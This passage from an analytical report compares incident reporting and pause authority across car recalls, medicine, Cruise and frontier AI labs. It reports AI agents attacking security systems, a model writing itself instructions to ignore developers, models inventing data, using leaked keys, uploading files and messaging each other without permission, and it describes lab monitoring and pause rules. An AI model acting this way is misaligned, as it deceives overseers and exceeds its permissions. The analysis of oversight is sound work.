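Valukas found no evidence that anyone had knowingly concealed a safety defect. This fits Vaughan's account of structural secrecy fairly well for the years up to about 2009, when staff misunderstood what the switch did. It fits the last years less well, because ignorance was by then a poor explanation for GM's silence. The Justice Department's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* reports that GM admitted failing to disclose the defect to the regulator and misleading consumers. The admission covers spring 2012 to February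 2014, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*.

### What studies of recall timing can show

Kaitlin Wowak and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, studied 4,271 recalls by 92 American medical-product companies from 2002 to 2013. Companies with women on their boards announced the most serious recalls 28 days (35 percent) sooner than companies with all-male boards. They also made 120 percent more recalls for minor faults, where managers have more freedom to decide whether to recall a product.

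The difference is large, but it doesn't show that appointing a woman makes a company act faster. Companies that appoint women may also be better run, more closely watched or larger. More minor recalls could mean more caution or more faulty products. Boards rarely vote on individual recalls, so any effect would probably come through the managers they choose and the questions they ask.

Meike Eilert and colleagues (2017) found in *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* that American carmakers took longer to recall vehicles when the suspected problem was more severe. A company may hesitate because a serious defect brings lawsuits and bad publicity, or its committees may demand more proof before admitting to one. Serious problems may also be technically harder to diagnose, and the correlation alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

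Carmakers may also be strategic about when they announce a recall. Ujjal Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, examined 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73 percent came in clusters. The first company to announce a recall in a cluster suffered a stock-market penalty up to 67 percent larger than the penalties for those that followed. This gives a company with a recall ready a reason to wait for a competitor to go first.

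Many recalls would fall close together by chance, since the sample averages one every five or six days. A rival's recall can also prompt engineers to check the same part in their own cars, which is what a safety regulator would want. To show that companies were hiding their recalls among others, researchers would need internal records of when each recall was ready and why the company delayed it.

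All three studies also leave out defects that never led to a recall, so a company that recalls its easy cases quickly and ignores its hard ones will look prompt in data like these. Recall counts can also mislead. GM had announced 44 recalls in 2014 by the middle of June, covering more than 20 million vehicles, mainly because it had finally started looking for defects.

### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

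Much like the FDA, OpenAI separates advice from decision-making. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses how dangerous its most advanced models could be and whether their safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to leadership. The 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets these rules, gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints.

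The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above them and oversees the company's safety practices. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a model's release until its concerns were met, and under the framework the board can reverse management's decisions. These powers make for a stronger check than an advisory group, but the power to delay releases was little use against the Hugging Face prototype, which OpenAI never planned to release. A board committee also meets too rarely to supervise experiments, and it depends on managers to tell it what is going wrong. GM's recall committee also had authority, but nobody had told it about the deaths.

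In practice, the person best placed to stop a run is whoever is on call. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) sets out new rules for these people. When monitoring software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The software should send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the problem, so a pause should come within an hour of detection. On July 19, responders took five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the runs.

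The rule's main strength is that anyone who wants to continue has to justify doing so. Responders also no longer have to persuade a busy superior before acting, which should make it easier for someone junior to stop an expensive experiment.

One weakness of the rule is that it covers only the most severe alerts, so it depends on how the software classifies them, and GM's experience shows how much classification can affect the outcome. The rule also says "expected to", which is weaker than "must", and OpenAI has not said who, if anyone, can overrule the responders. In August it was still building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answered an alert. The rule could also become less effective if false alarms are common, because people who have cleared fifty in a row may clear the next one too quickly.

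Authority to restart a system is less settled than authority to stop it. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" for incidents of model misbehaviour, including who may pause an activity and who may approve its return, but the plan doesn't name anyone for either role. The omission is surprising, given how badly the July 7 restart went.

### The August 2026 pause

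On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

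According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold so that it could work out stronger protections. OpenAI paused only some of its work, which Forlini reports was its first pause for safety reasons. It had begun part of that pause because of the Hugging Face incident, before it assessed Astra as possibly Critical.

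| Activity | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Paused them immediately after the Hugging Face incident and soon resumed some under tighter controls |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models meant for release | Paused it for two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security standard | Paused it from August 7, with many tasks still on hold on August 18 |
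| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Held it back until August 28 |
| Smaller training runs and tests | Continued them under stricter controls |
| Other research and customer products | Continued them |

OpenAI has not published exact dates for the two-week pause, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) places it after the Hugging Face incident, which the company discovered on July 20. If the pause began straight away, it was over or nearly over by the time OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical. In that case, OpenAI stopped the training because of the incident, not the threshold. The company made this less clear by telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

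On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. It also said in the announcement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and that it had restarted the large training run four days earlier. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had treated Astra as potentially Critical since August 7 and had spent those weeks tightening security, so this order of events is less alarming than it sounds. But outsiders did not learn that Astra had crossed the threshold until OpenAI had already decided that it could safely continue.

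OpenAI supported its decision with a test modelled on the July incident. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a big improvement on a fault that had caused real harm, but the test, like Anthropic's new hacking exercise, mainly guards against a repeat of the same incident.

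OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it was written. OpenAI had good reason to change the framework, because it covered models used only internally inadequately. But rewriting a rule just as it becomes burdensome invites suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July.

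OpenAI could address much of that suspicion by publishing the old and new rules side by side and explaining which August decisions the new rules would have changed. It has promised to involve outside organisations in the revision. They will be more useful if they see the draft before the company finalises it.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic said on August 14 that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more publicly cautious company. The contrast is partly in how the companies presented their positions, because Anthropic had already paused some of its own testing and training in July.

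Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with regular public risk reports and a much narrower commitment to delay, which applied mainly if it was ahead of its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The company argued that pausing alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on. That may be true, but the decision to stop now depends partly on Anthropic's view of its rivals, which outsiders cannot easily check.

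The 2024 version of the policy gave the final say on whether safeguards were adequate to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Naming two people avoids the problem at GM, where everyone shared responsibility. However, the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position.

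Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and lower warning thresholds. When a model reaches a warning threshold, the company prepares a response plan for review by internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. A model that has reached a critical level should not be generally released until the relevant body judges its safety case adequate. This process suits launch decisions, which can tolerate a few weeks' delay. But the framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's 30-minute rule and does not specify who would stop an experiment that was going wrong overnight.

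### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

The best argument for fixing a threshold in advance is that people choose it before they know what they will lose by applying it. Once a model is nearly finished, or a car is on sale, everyone involved has reasons to interpret the evidence favourably. A published threshold also lets outsiders ask why a company did not stop. After the recall, Barra told Congress that GM now treated a stall as a safety issue and would act whenever a defect had caused it. That rule would have taken the most damaging decision of 2005 away from the committees.

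Thresholds work less well when nobody knows what to measure. The Critical threshold concerns what a model can do, but the July attack resulted from how models used abilities they already had. GPT-5.6 Sol took part even though OpenAI had rated it "High", one level below Critical. People can also disagree about how many systems count as "many" in the definition, and OpenAI needed more than three weeks to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer. A company under pressure can interpret such words in its own favour, avoid running the test that would settle the matter, or change the rule. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

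People using their judgement can respond to something nobody foresaw, as Anthropic did when it stopped its tests within a day. But the advice to keep going on June 27 was also a judgement, as was GM's view that drivers could simply steer a stalled car to the side of the road. Whether judgement works seems to depend heavily on who exercises it and what they have just seen happen to someone else.

Organisations should probably use fixed rules for short stops and judgement for restarts. When a company is only testing its own models, a short stop disrupts so little that weak evidence is enough to trigger one. OpenAI's two-week pause lasted as long as 84 false alarms that each halt one run for four hours, and it affected far more than one run. A restart deserves more thought, because by then people have had time to collect the facts. The person who approves the restart should not be responsible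 for the schedule, and should write down what went wrong, what has changed and what would justify stopping again.

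## What must be reported to outsiders, and who can order a stop

A company can write down exactly what went wrong before it restarts a system without showing the record to anyone outside. Reporting laws limit that freedom by letting a regulator, and sometimes the public, learn of an incident in time to question the company's decision to carry on.

Any reporting rule must specify what event triggers a report, when the deadline starts to run, who receives the report and what the recipient can do about it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, adds other choices, such as whether near misses count and whether reporters can stay anonymous. These details make a large difference. Under a law that covered only crashes, for example, regulators would have received no reports about the MD-11's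 bearings until the aircraft crashed in Louisville.

### When a company has to know

An American carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. Because the deadline starts only when the company reaches that conclusion, the rule can penalise companies that investigate harder. Suppose two carmakers each receive 20 complaints about stalling engines. One investigates at once, finds a defect within a month and has to announce a recall, while the other asks for more data and still has no defect to report a year later.

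General Motors avoided concluding for years that stalling was a safety defect by treating it as a matter of convenience. A federal court had already ruled in 1983, in another case against GM, that a carmaker cannot escape its duty by declining to reach a conclusion. The ruling helps the regulator, which must still show what the company should have concluded, usually from old documents and long after the event.

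Companies have less room for delay when a specific event triggers the duty to report. Drug companies must send the FDA any report of a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of receiving it. Andrews (2015) explains in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* that they don't have to judge whether the drug was responsible, or even whether the report is accurate. A company that doubts the link can say so in its report, but it can't put off reporting until it has resolved the doubt.

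Companies can still influence whether an event counts. They can downgrade a reaction to less than "serious" or misstate the date they heard of it, and Andrews notes that the FDA has written to companies to complain about both. French law leaves even more to the judgement of owners of hazardous plants, who must report incidents likely to cause harm "at the earliest convenience". Etienne (2010), in *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers*, asked France's most hazardous chemical plants what they would do after an incident. Of the 76 or so that replied, about six said they would report it immediately and four said they would not report it. The rest would assess it internally before deciding. The inspector would therefore hear from these plants only about incidents they had decided were worth reporting, though the internal assessment may be quick and sensible.

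### The main rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can the recipient stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | Report of a serious, unexpected reaction | 15 days from receipt | FDA | Yes, it can withdraw approval |
| US medical devices | Learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned dangerously | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA | Yes, it can order a recall |
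| US order on automated-vehicle crashes | A crash with the automated system in use at or just before impact | 5 days for serious crashes (1 day in 2023) | NHTSA | Not under this order, but it can order a recall if it establishes a defect |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving an advanced AI model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | No |
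| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident at a large AI developer | 72 hours | Office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | European Commission's AI Office | Yes, the Commission can require restriction or withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident linked to the system | 15 days, or less for deaths and widespread harm | National authorities | Yes |

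The FDA and NHTSA get their power to stop a product from laws other than the reporting rules. A regulator that receives an alarming report therefore still has to start a separate procedure, in which it often has the burden of proof.

The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. The duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, was due to begin that same month, but the EU has since agreed to postpone the rules for most of these systems until December 2027.

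New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, and its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. But neither state can use its reporting law to halt a model, so a developer could report an incident on time and keep the model running.

California's trigger for reporting is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether it had to be reported would depend on a judgement about catastrophic risk, which the developer makes first.

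### How often companies report late

The best evidence on compliance comes from medicine, because the FDA records both when a company says it learned of an event and when the report arrived. Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic used those dates to examine more than 1.6 million urgent drug reports from 2004 to mid-2014. About 90 percent arrived within the 15-day deadline. The other 160,383 were late, and 40,464 of those involved a death, according to Medical Xpress (2015). Almost 40,000 of the late reports took more than six months.

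Companies were late with about 12 percent of reports involving a death and about 9 percent of the others, according to totals calculated from Andrews's figures. The researchers suggest this may be because companies take longer to verify deaths. But Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* points out that the rule allows no extra time for that, and verification hardly explains a delay of six months.

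Weak enforcement probably contributes to late reporting. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the maker fails to submit legally required reports, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* reports that Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the study, said the agency had taken no disciplinary action over late reports. Withdrawing a useful medicine because of late reports would punish patients too, so companies have little reason to expect it. A smaller penalty that the FDA actually used would be a better deterrent.

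Ten years later, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic, Redberg and colleagues (2025) did a similar study of medical devices, *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*. They compared the dates on 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, and found that 71 percent had arrived within the 30-day limit.

The most widely quoted result, that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, and roughly two-thirds of those took more than six months. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent of those on the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent for the lowest-risk, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

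Device reports show the opposite pattern from the drug study. According to BMJ Group, 7.4 percent of reports about deaths were demonstrably late, compared with 12.8 percent for injuries and 14 percent for malfunctions. Device makers may treat deaths as more urgent. But MedTech Dive reports that companies often misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions, so the figure for deaths may be too low. Either way, the drug study does not show that companies in general hold back reports of the most serious harm.

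Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late device reports. BD, an infusion pump maker with one of the highest counts, told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020. If so, BD's count is high partly because it searched its files, and a company that never searched would appear more prompt. Anthropic similarly searched its old test runs in July 2026 and found incidents months after they happened. Regulators should treat reports from such searches differently from complaints that a company received but delayed reporting, or companies will have a reason not to search.

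Neither study shows how many patients the delays harmed or whether the companies delayed on purpose. Both count only reports that eventually arrived.

### Incidents that never reach a regulator

Unreported incidents are much harder to count, because the regulator usually depends on the company to learn of them. Britain's safety authorities concluded that employers under-reported most events except deaths, but assumed that the most hazardous plants reported nearly everything they had to. Etienne notes that this assumption seems to have rested on inspectors' closeness to those plants and on trust between inspectors and operators.

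A chemical plant that Etienne studied in France gives a reason to doubt that assumption. The American-owned plant had gone 15 years without a formal notice from the inspectorate, and its senior inspector praised its transparency. Then the stirrer in one of its reaction vessels failed twice, first because of a power cut and later because of a software fault, and both times the reaction ran out of control. A catch tank and a filter contained almost all of the toxic gas, but if they had failed too, the plant could have released a large cloud of it.

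The managers recorded both incidents, told the parent company and asked outside researchers to help prevent another. They did not tell the inspector, although French law required it and they knew the law well. Some staff saw the incidents as proof that the safety equipment worked, much as Dillon and Tinsley's participants gave managers credit for near misses.

The manager responsible for safety said the plant hadn't reported its incidents to the state because external reporting was not in the company's culture and because an inspector had suspended production at a sister plant after it reported an incident. But the managers had already kept quiet about their own incidents before that suspension, so it can't have been the original reason. Etienne thinks the company's internal rules mattered more. Staff followed those rules closely, and the rules required them to report incidents to headquarters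 but not to the state.

The fear of a shutdown is still worth taking seriously, because another plant wrote on its questionnaire that it would "never again" report an incident. French authorities imposed only 96 suspensions in 2007, when more than 51,000 sites needed a permit to operate. But a manager deciding whether to report a serious incident needs to know the chance of suspension after reporting one, which could be much higher. The penalty for not reporting was small by comparison. The minimum fine was €1,500, and a court fined the oil company Total €2,000 for failing to report a refinery spill.

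This is only one plant, and Etienne found it because its managers had asked for help, so it may have been more open than most. The national figures suggest the problem is wider. Of 135 chemical-industry events in France's database for 2006, Etienne judged that 108 were very likely to have been visible from outside, for example because of a fire, an explosion or dead fish. Unless most dangerous faults are visible from outside, the database is missing many of them. When an AI model misbehaves, there is usually nothing an outsider could see.

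### Cruise

The Cruise case shows that a prompt report can still mislead. On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision, and the taxi began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

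A human driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise might reasonably have argued that its car could not have avoided the second. But the dragging was what regulators most needed to know about when deciding whether the fleet should stay on the road, because every car running the same software might do the same after a similar crash.

Cruise's staff met officials the next day. They played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise described what the video showed. According to Jalopnik's *GM's Cruise Didn't Admit To Pedestrian Crash*, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with the mayor's office. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

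On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department could act within weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate, and misrepresenting safety information was a ground for suspension. Unlike NHTSA, the department did not first have to prove that the cars were defective. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country.

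Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But it did not conclude that staff had concealed the truth in the meetings, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

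The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noticed that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report left out GM's internal discussions. It quoted Cruise's at length. Because of the omission, readers can't judge whether GM, Cruise's parent company, influenced what Cruise told regulators. The omission doesn't discredit the firm's findings about Cruise, which are detailed and unflattering.

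In September 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports. Two months later Cruise agreed to pay another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes the offence as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. That is much harsher than the law firm's finding, but the firm's finding was about the meetings and the charge was about the written report.

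Prosecutors agreed to defer the case if Cruise cooperated and sent them annual reports. They credited the company for its prompt internal investigation, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. The two fines came to $2 million, which GM could easily afford. Losing the permits did far more damage, and GM gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024. A company deciding how much to tell a regulator probably worries more about a suspension than a fine. Cruise's experience suggests that hiding a bad fact can make a suspension more likely if the regulator finds out.

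### OpenAI's voluntary scheme

OpenAI set up its own disclosure scheme in September 2026, after outsiders exposed an incident it had not reported. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

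OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages did not clearly fit either category. The episode was still a useful warning because it showed agents writing to outside websites without permission. Rules based on harm tend to overlook such near misses.

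The new scheme covers misaligned behaviour whether or not it harmed anyone. OpenAI launched it on September 16 with reports on six incidents, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

- An unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions to itself in the summaries it used to keep track of long tasks, including instructions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
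- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source.
- A model searched public code on GitHub for leaked access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still couldn't get the company earnings data it wanted, it made the data up.
- On two occasions, models uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
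- Models in separate training runs used an internal software repository to exchange requests and answers.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites to share it, although their instructions were to use only local files.

None of these did damage comparable to the Hugging Face attack, and most would probably fall outside California's definition of a critical incident. Knowing about them is still useful to other developers, because several look like milder versions of what the agents did in July.

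Any OpenAI employee can flag a case for its safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI promises to publish a report within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving other organisations, take longer. The delay is understandable, since the victim of a break-in may need time to secure its systems, but it means that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would fall into the slowest category. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice first, which would solve much of the problem if it did so routinely.

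Discovery can take much longer than disclosure. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed the six incidents in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, about 11 months before publication. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI did not notice the October incident until months later. A deadline of six business days does little to speed up reporting if a company takes half a year to notice an incident.

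An employee who is overruled after arguing that OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership. That would not have helped the two employees who had already emailed top executives about monitoring before the July attack. The appeal would be stronger if it went to someone outside OpenAI, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator. The scheme also gives nobody outside OpenAI the power to pause a model.

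Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard. A week earlier, Lehane (2026), writing on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had called for mandatory national safety requirements. If OpenAI means this, the voluntary scheme could serve as a trial for a law. A law would mainly need to add a fixed deadline for the largest cases and a penalty for missing it.

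### The order to withdraw two models

The US government has shown that it can take an AI model off the market without a reporting law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models returned on July 1. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

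An executive order the same month had called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Companies are unlikely to treat such requests as optional after seeing a competitor lose its two best products for 19 days.

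The government acted quickly, which matters when a model might be dangerous, but outsiders have little to check its decisions against. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information. California, by contrast, relied on published grounds when it suspended Cruise. Without known criteria, the public would struggle to tell if a government stopped a safe model for political reasons or let a dangerous one return too early. Withdrawing a model from customers also does not necessarily stop its developer from using it internally, where the Hugging Face attack began.

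### Objections to mandatory reporting

Companies may hide more if they think a report will lead to a shutdown, as managers at the French plant said they did. One answer is to send some reports to a body that cannot punish anyone. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. But NASA cannot ground an aircraft, so this kind of reporting suits near misses and minor errors better than faults that may need an immediate stop. A sensible system would probably combine confidential reporting of near misses with compulsory reporting of serious incidents to a regulator.

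Regulators may also receive more reports than they can use. Everhart and colleagues studied device reports that arrived at about 3,600 a day, nearly two-thirds of which concerned malfunctions. Regulators usually respond by requiring individual reports only for serious events and periodic summaries of the rest. The United States, Canada, Japan and China do this for medicines, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, while the EU also requires individual reports of non-serious reactions within 90 days. Summaries save time, but they can hide an unusual case that a specialist would have recognised.

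Early reports are often wrong. Anthropic revised its account of its incidents within two months, and the FDA heavily restricted the diabetes drug Avandia in 2010, then concluded three years later that it did not raise the risk of heart problems. But a regulator can receive an uncertain report without acting on it, and can require the facts in two stages. China gives drug companies 24 hours to submit preliminary notice of a death that may be linked to a medicine, and 15 days to submit a full report. A similar rule for AI would have suited the Hugging Face attack, where the basic facts were available long before anyone understood why the agents behaved as they did.

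AI companies can also object that a detailed report may teach attackers how to exploit a flaw. That is a good reason to delay publication, but it hardly justifies withholding the report from a regulator that can keep it confidential. A harder objection is that nobody yet knows which kinds of AI misbehaviour matter most, so a law written now may require companies to report the wrong things. A legislature could name a few clear triggers for reporting, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, and let a regulator add to the list. That trigger would have required OpenAI to report the July attack, even though no one was hurt, and Anthropic to report the break-ins it found in its files.

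## What AI companies say and do after incidents in public products

Most people learn of an AI incident from the press, which usually gives the company's side as a short statement or a link to a blog post. Two research teams have studied large numbers of these responses.

### What two studies of responses found

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used one news article for each of 9,705 entries from three public collections: the AI Incident Database (1,200), the AIAAIC repository (1,478) and an OECD monitor (7,027). A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed any actions that people or organisations had taken in response, and found some in 6,902 articles. It then labelled 6,893 of these articles with up to five of 32 response types each. The table gives the main results as ranges because the three collections differ.

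| Response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, other financial measures or limits on sale | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

When the press reported any response, the response included a restriction or withdrawal in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. Across all 9,705 entries, the share is between 14 and 18 percent, although some of the extra entries did not describe an AI incident.

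Companies probably withdraw products less often than this suggests, because the restriction category also covers small changes. For example, when OpenAI made ChatGPT remind people to take breaks, the model labelled that a restriction. Popchanovska and colleagues give no separate figure for full withdrawals. The labels also miss some restrictions. The technology site CNET paused its AI-written articles after finding mistakes in them, but neither entry on the case has a restriction label.

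The low figure for denial is even less reliable. In a test on 300 entries, either the model or the first human annotator marked 42 as denial, but both marked only 15. One entry was labelled denial because an executive had told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you." More importantly, journalists rarely have anything to report when a company says nothing, so the authors think they have underestimated avoidance.

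Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from whoever built or ran the system. They had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that only five met the database's own definition, which requires a public and direct acknowledgement. Many of the rest recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers, while others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist. One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. In these five responses, the companies promised to learn but said almost nothing about what they would do differently.

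Richards and colleagues found no sign that a company is more likely to respond when everyone knows it is responsible. The same organisation had built and run the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. That is 16 incidents where about 22 would be expected, a gap that could be due to chance. Incidents with no identifiable company made up 29 percent of those with a tagged response, compared with 9 percent of all incidents. But a company nobody can identify cannot respond, so those tags must record other people's reactions and provide little evidence of how companies behave.

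Comparisons between individual cases are more useful, though tentative. Large technology companies gave fuller responses when a regulator had authority over the harm, and perhaps also when the victim was an organisation. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay offended its users, but opened an inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation.

Companies also tended to hold someone else responsible. The developer of a sepsis-prediction system that performed badly in a hospital said its customers could adjust the model themselves. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-generated articles under fake names, blamed the articles' supplier. After fake nude images of schoolgirls circulated in New Jersey, lawmakers focused on punishing people who make such images and paid little attention to the social networks that let people share them anonymously.

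Both studies share the biases of the press. Journalists prefer to cover surprising or controversial incidents, and the AI Incident Database consists almost entirely of reports in English, many submitted by a few prolific editors. Incidents go unreported when a company fixes a fault before any outsider notices or ignores a complaint until the customer gives up. The collections therefore miss many of the best and worst responses, and their percentages are a better guide to news coverage than to how companies behave.

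### Common reasons for carrying on

Neither study classifies the reasons companies give for keeping a product available, but a few recur. One is that the user broke the rules. This is a fair point if the user had to work hard to get around good safeguards, but it is much weaker if thousands of people misuse a feature in the same obvious way, because the company could have predicted that. It also doesn't address the harm to victims who never used the product.

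Companies often say that an incident was rare. How reassuring that is depends on how severe the harm is and how many people use the product, since a very low rate can still affect many people. Companies may also say they have already fixed the problem, usually before anyone outside has tested the fix. For example, Waymo said it had fixed the problem of its cars passing stopped school buses, but the cars continued to pass them.

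Some companies argue that the benefits outweigh the harm. This argument is more persuasive when the people who take the risk also receive the benefit, as with Tysabri, than when one person enjoys the product and another is harmed by it.

A company can also say that withdrawing a product would hurt people who rely on it. This argument is often decisive for a medicine. But reliance on a chatbot may itself be part of the harm, and would then be a reason to withdraw the chatbot carefully rather than keep it.

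### Grok and images of real people

Grok is a chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network, X, and developed by xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). In December 2025 the company gave all users tools for generating and editing images. By January people were using them to make realistic, sexualised pictures of real people, mostly women, without their consent. Researchers warned that some of the pictures appeared to show children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

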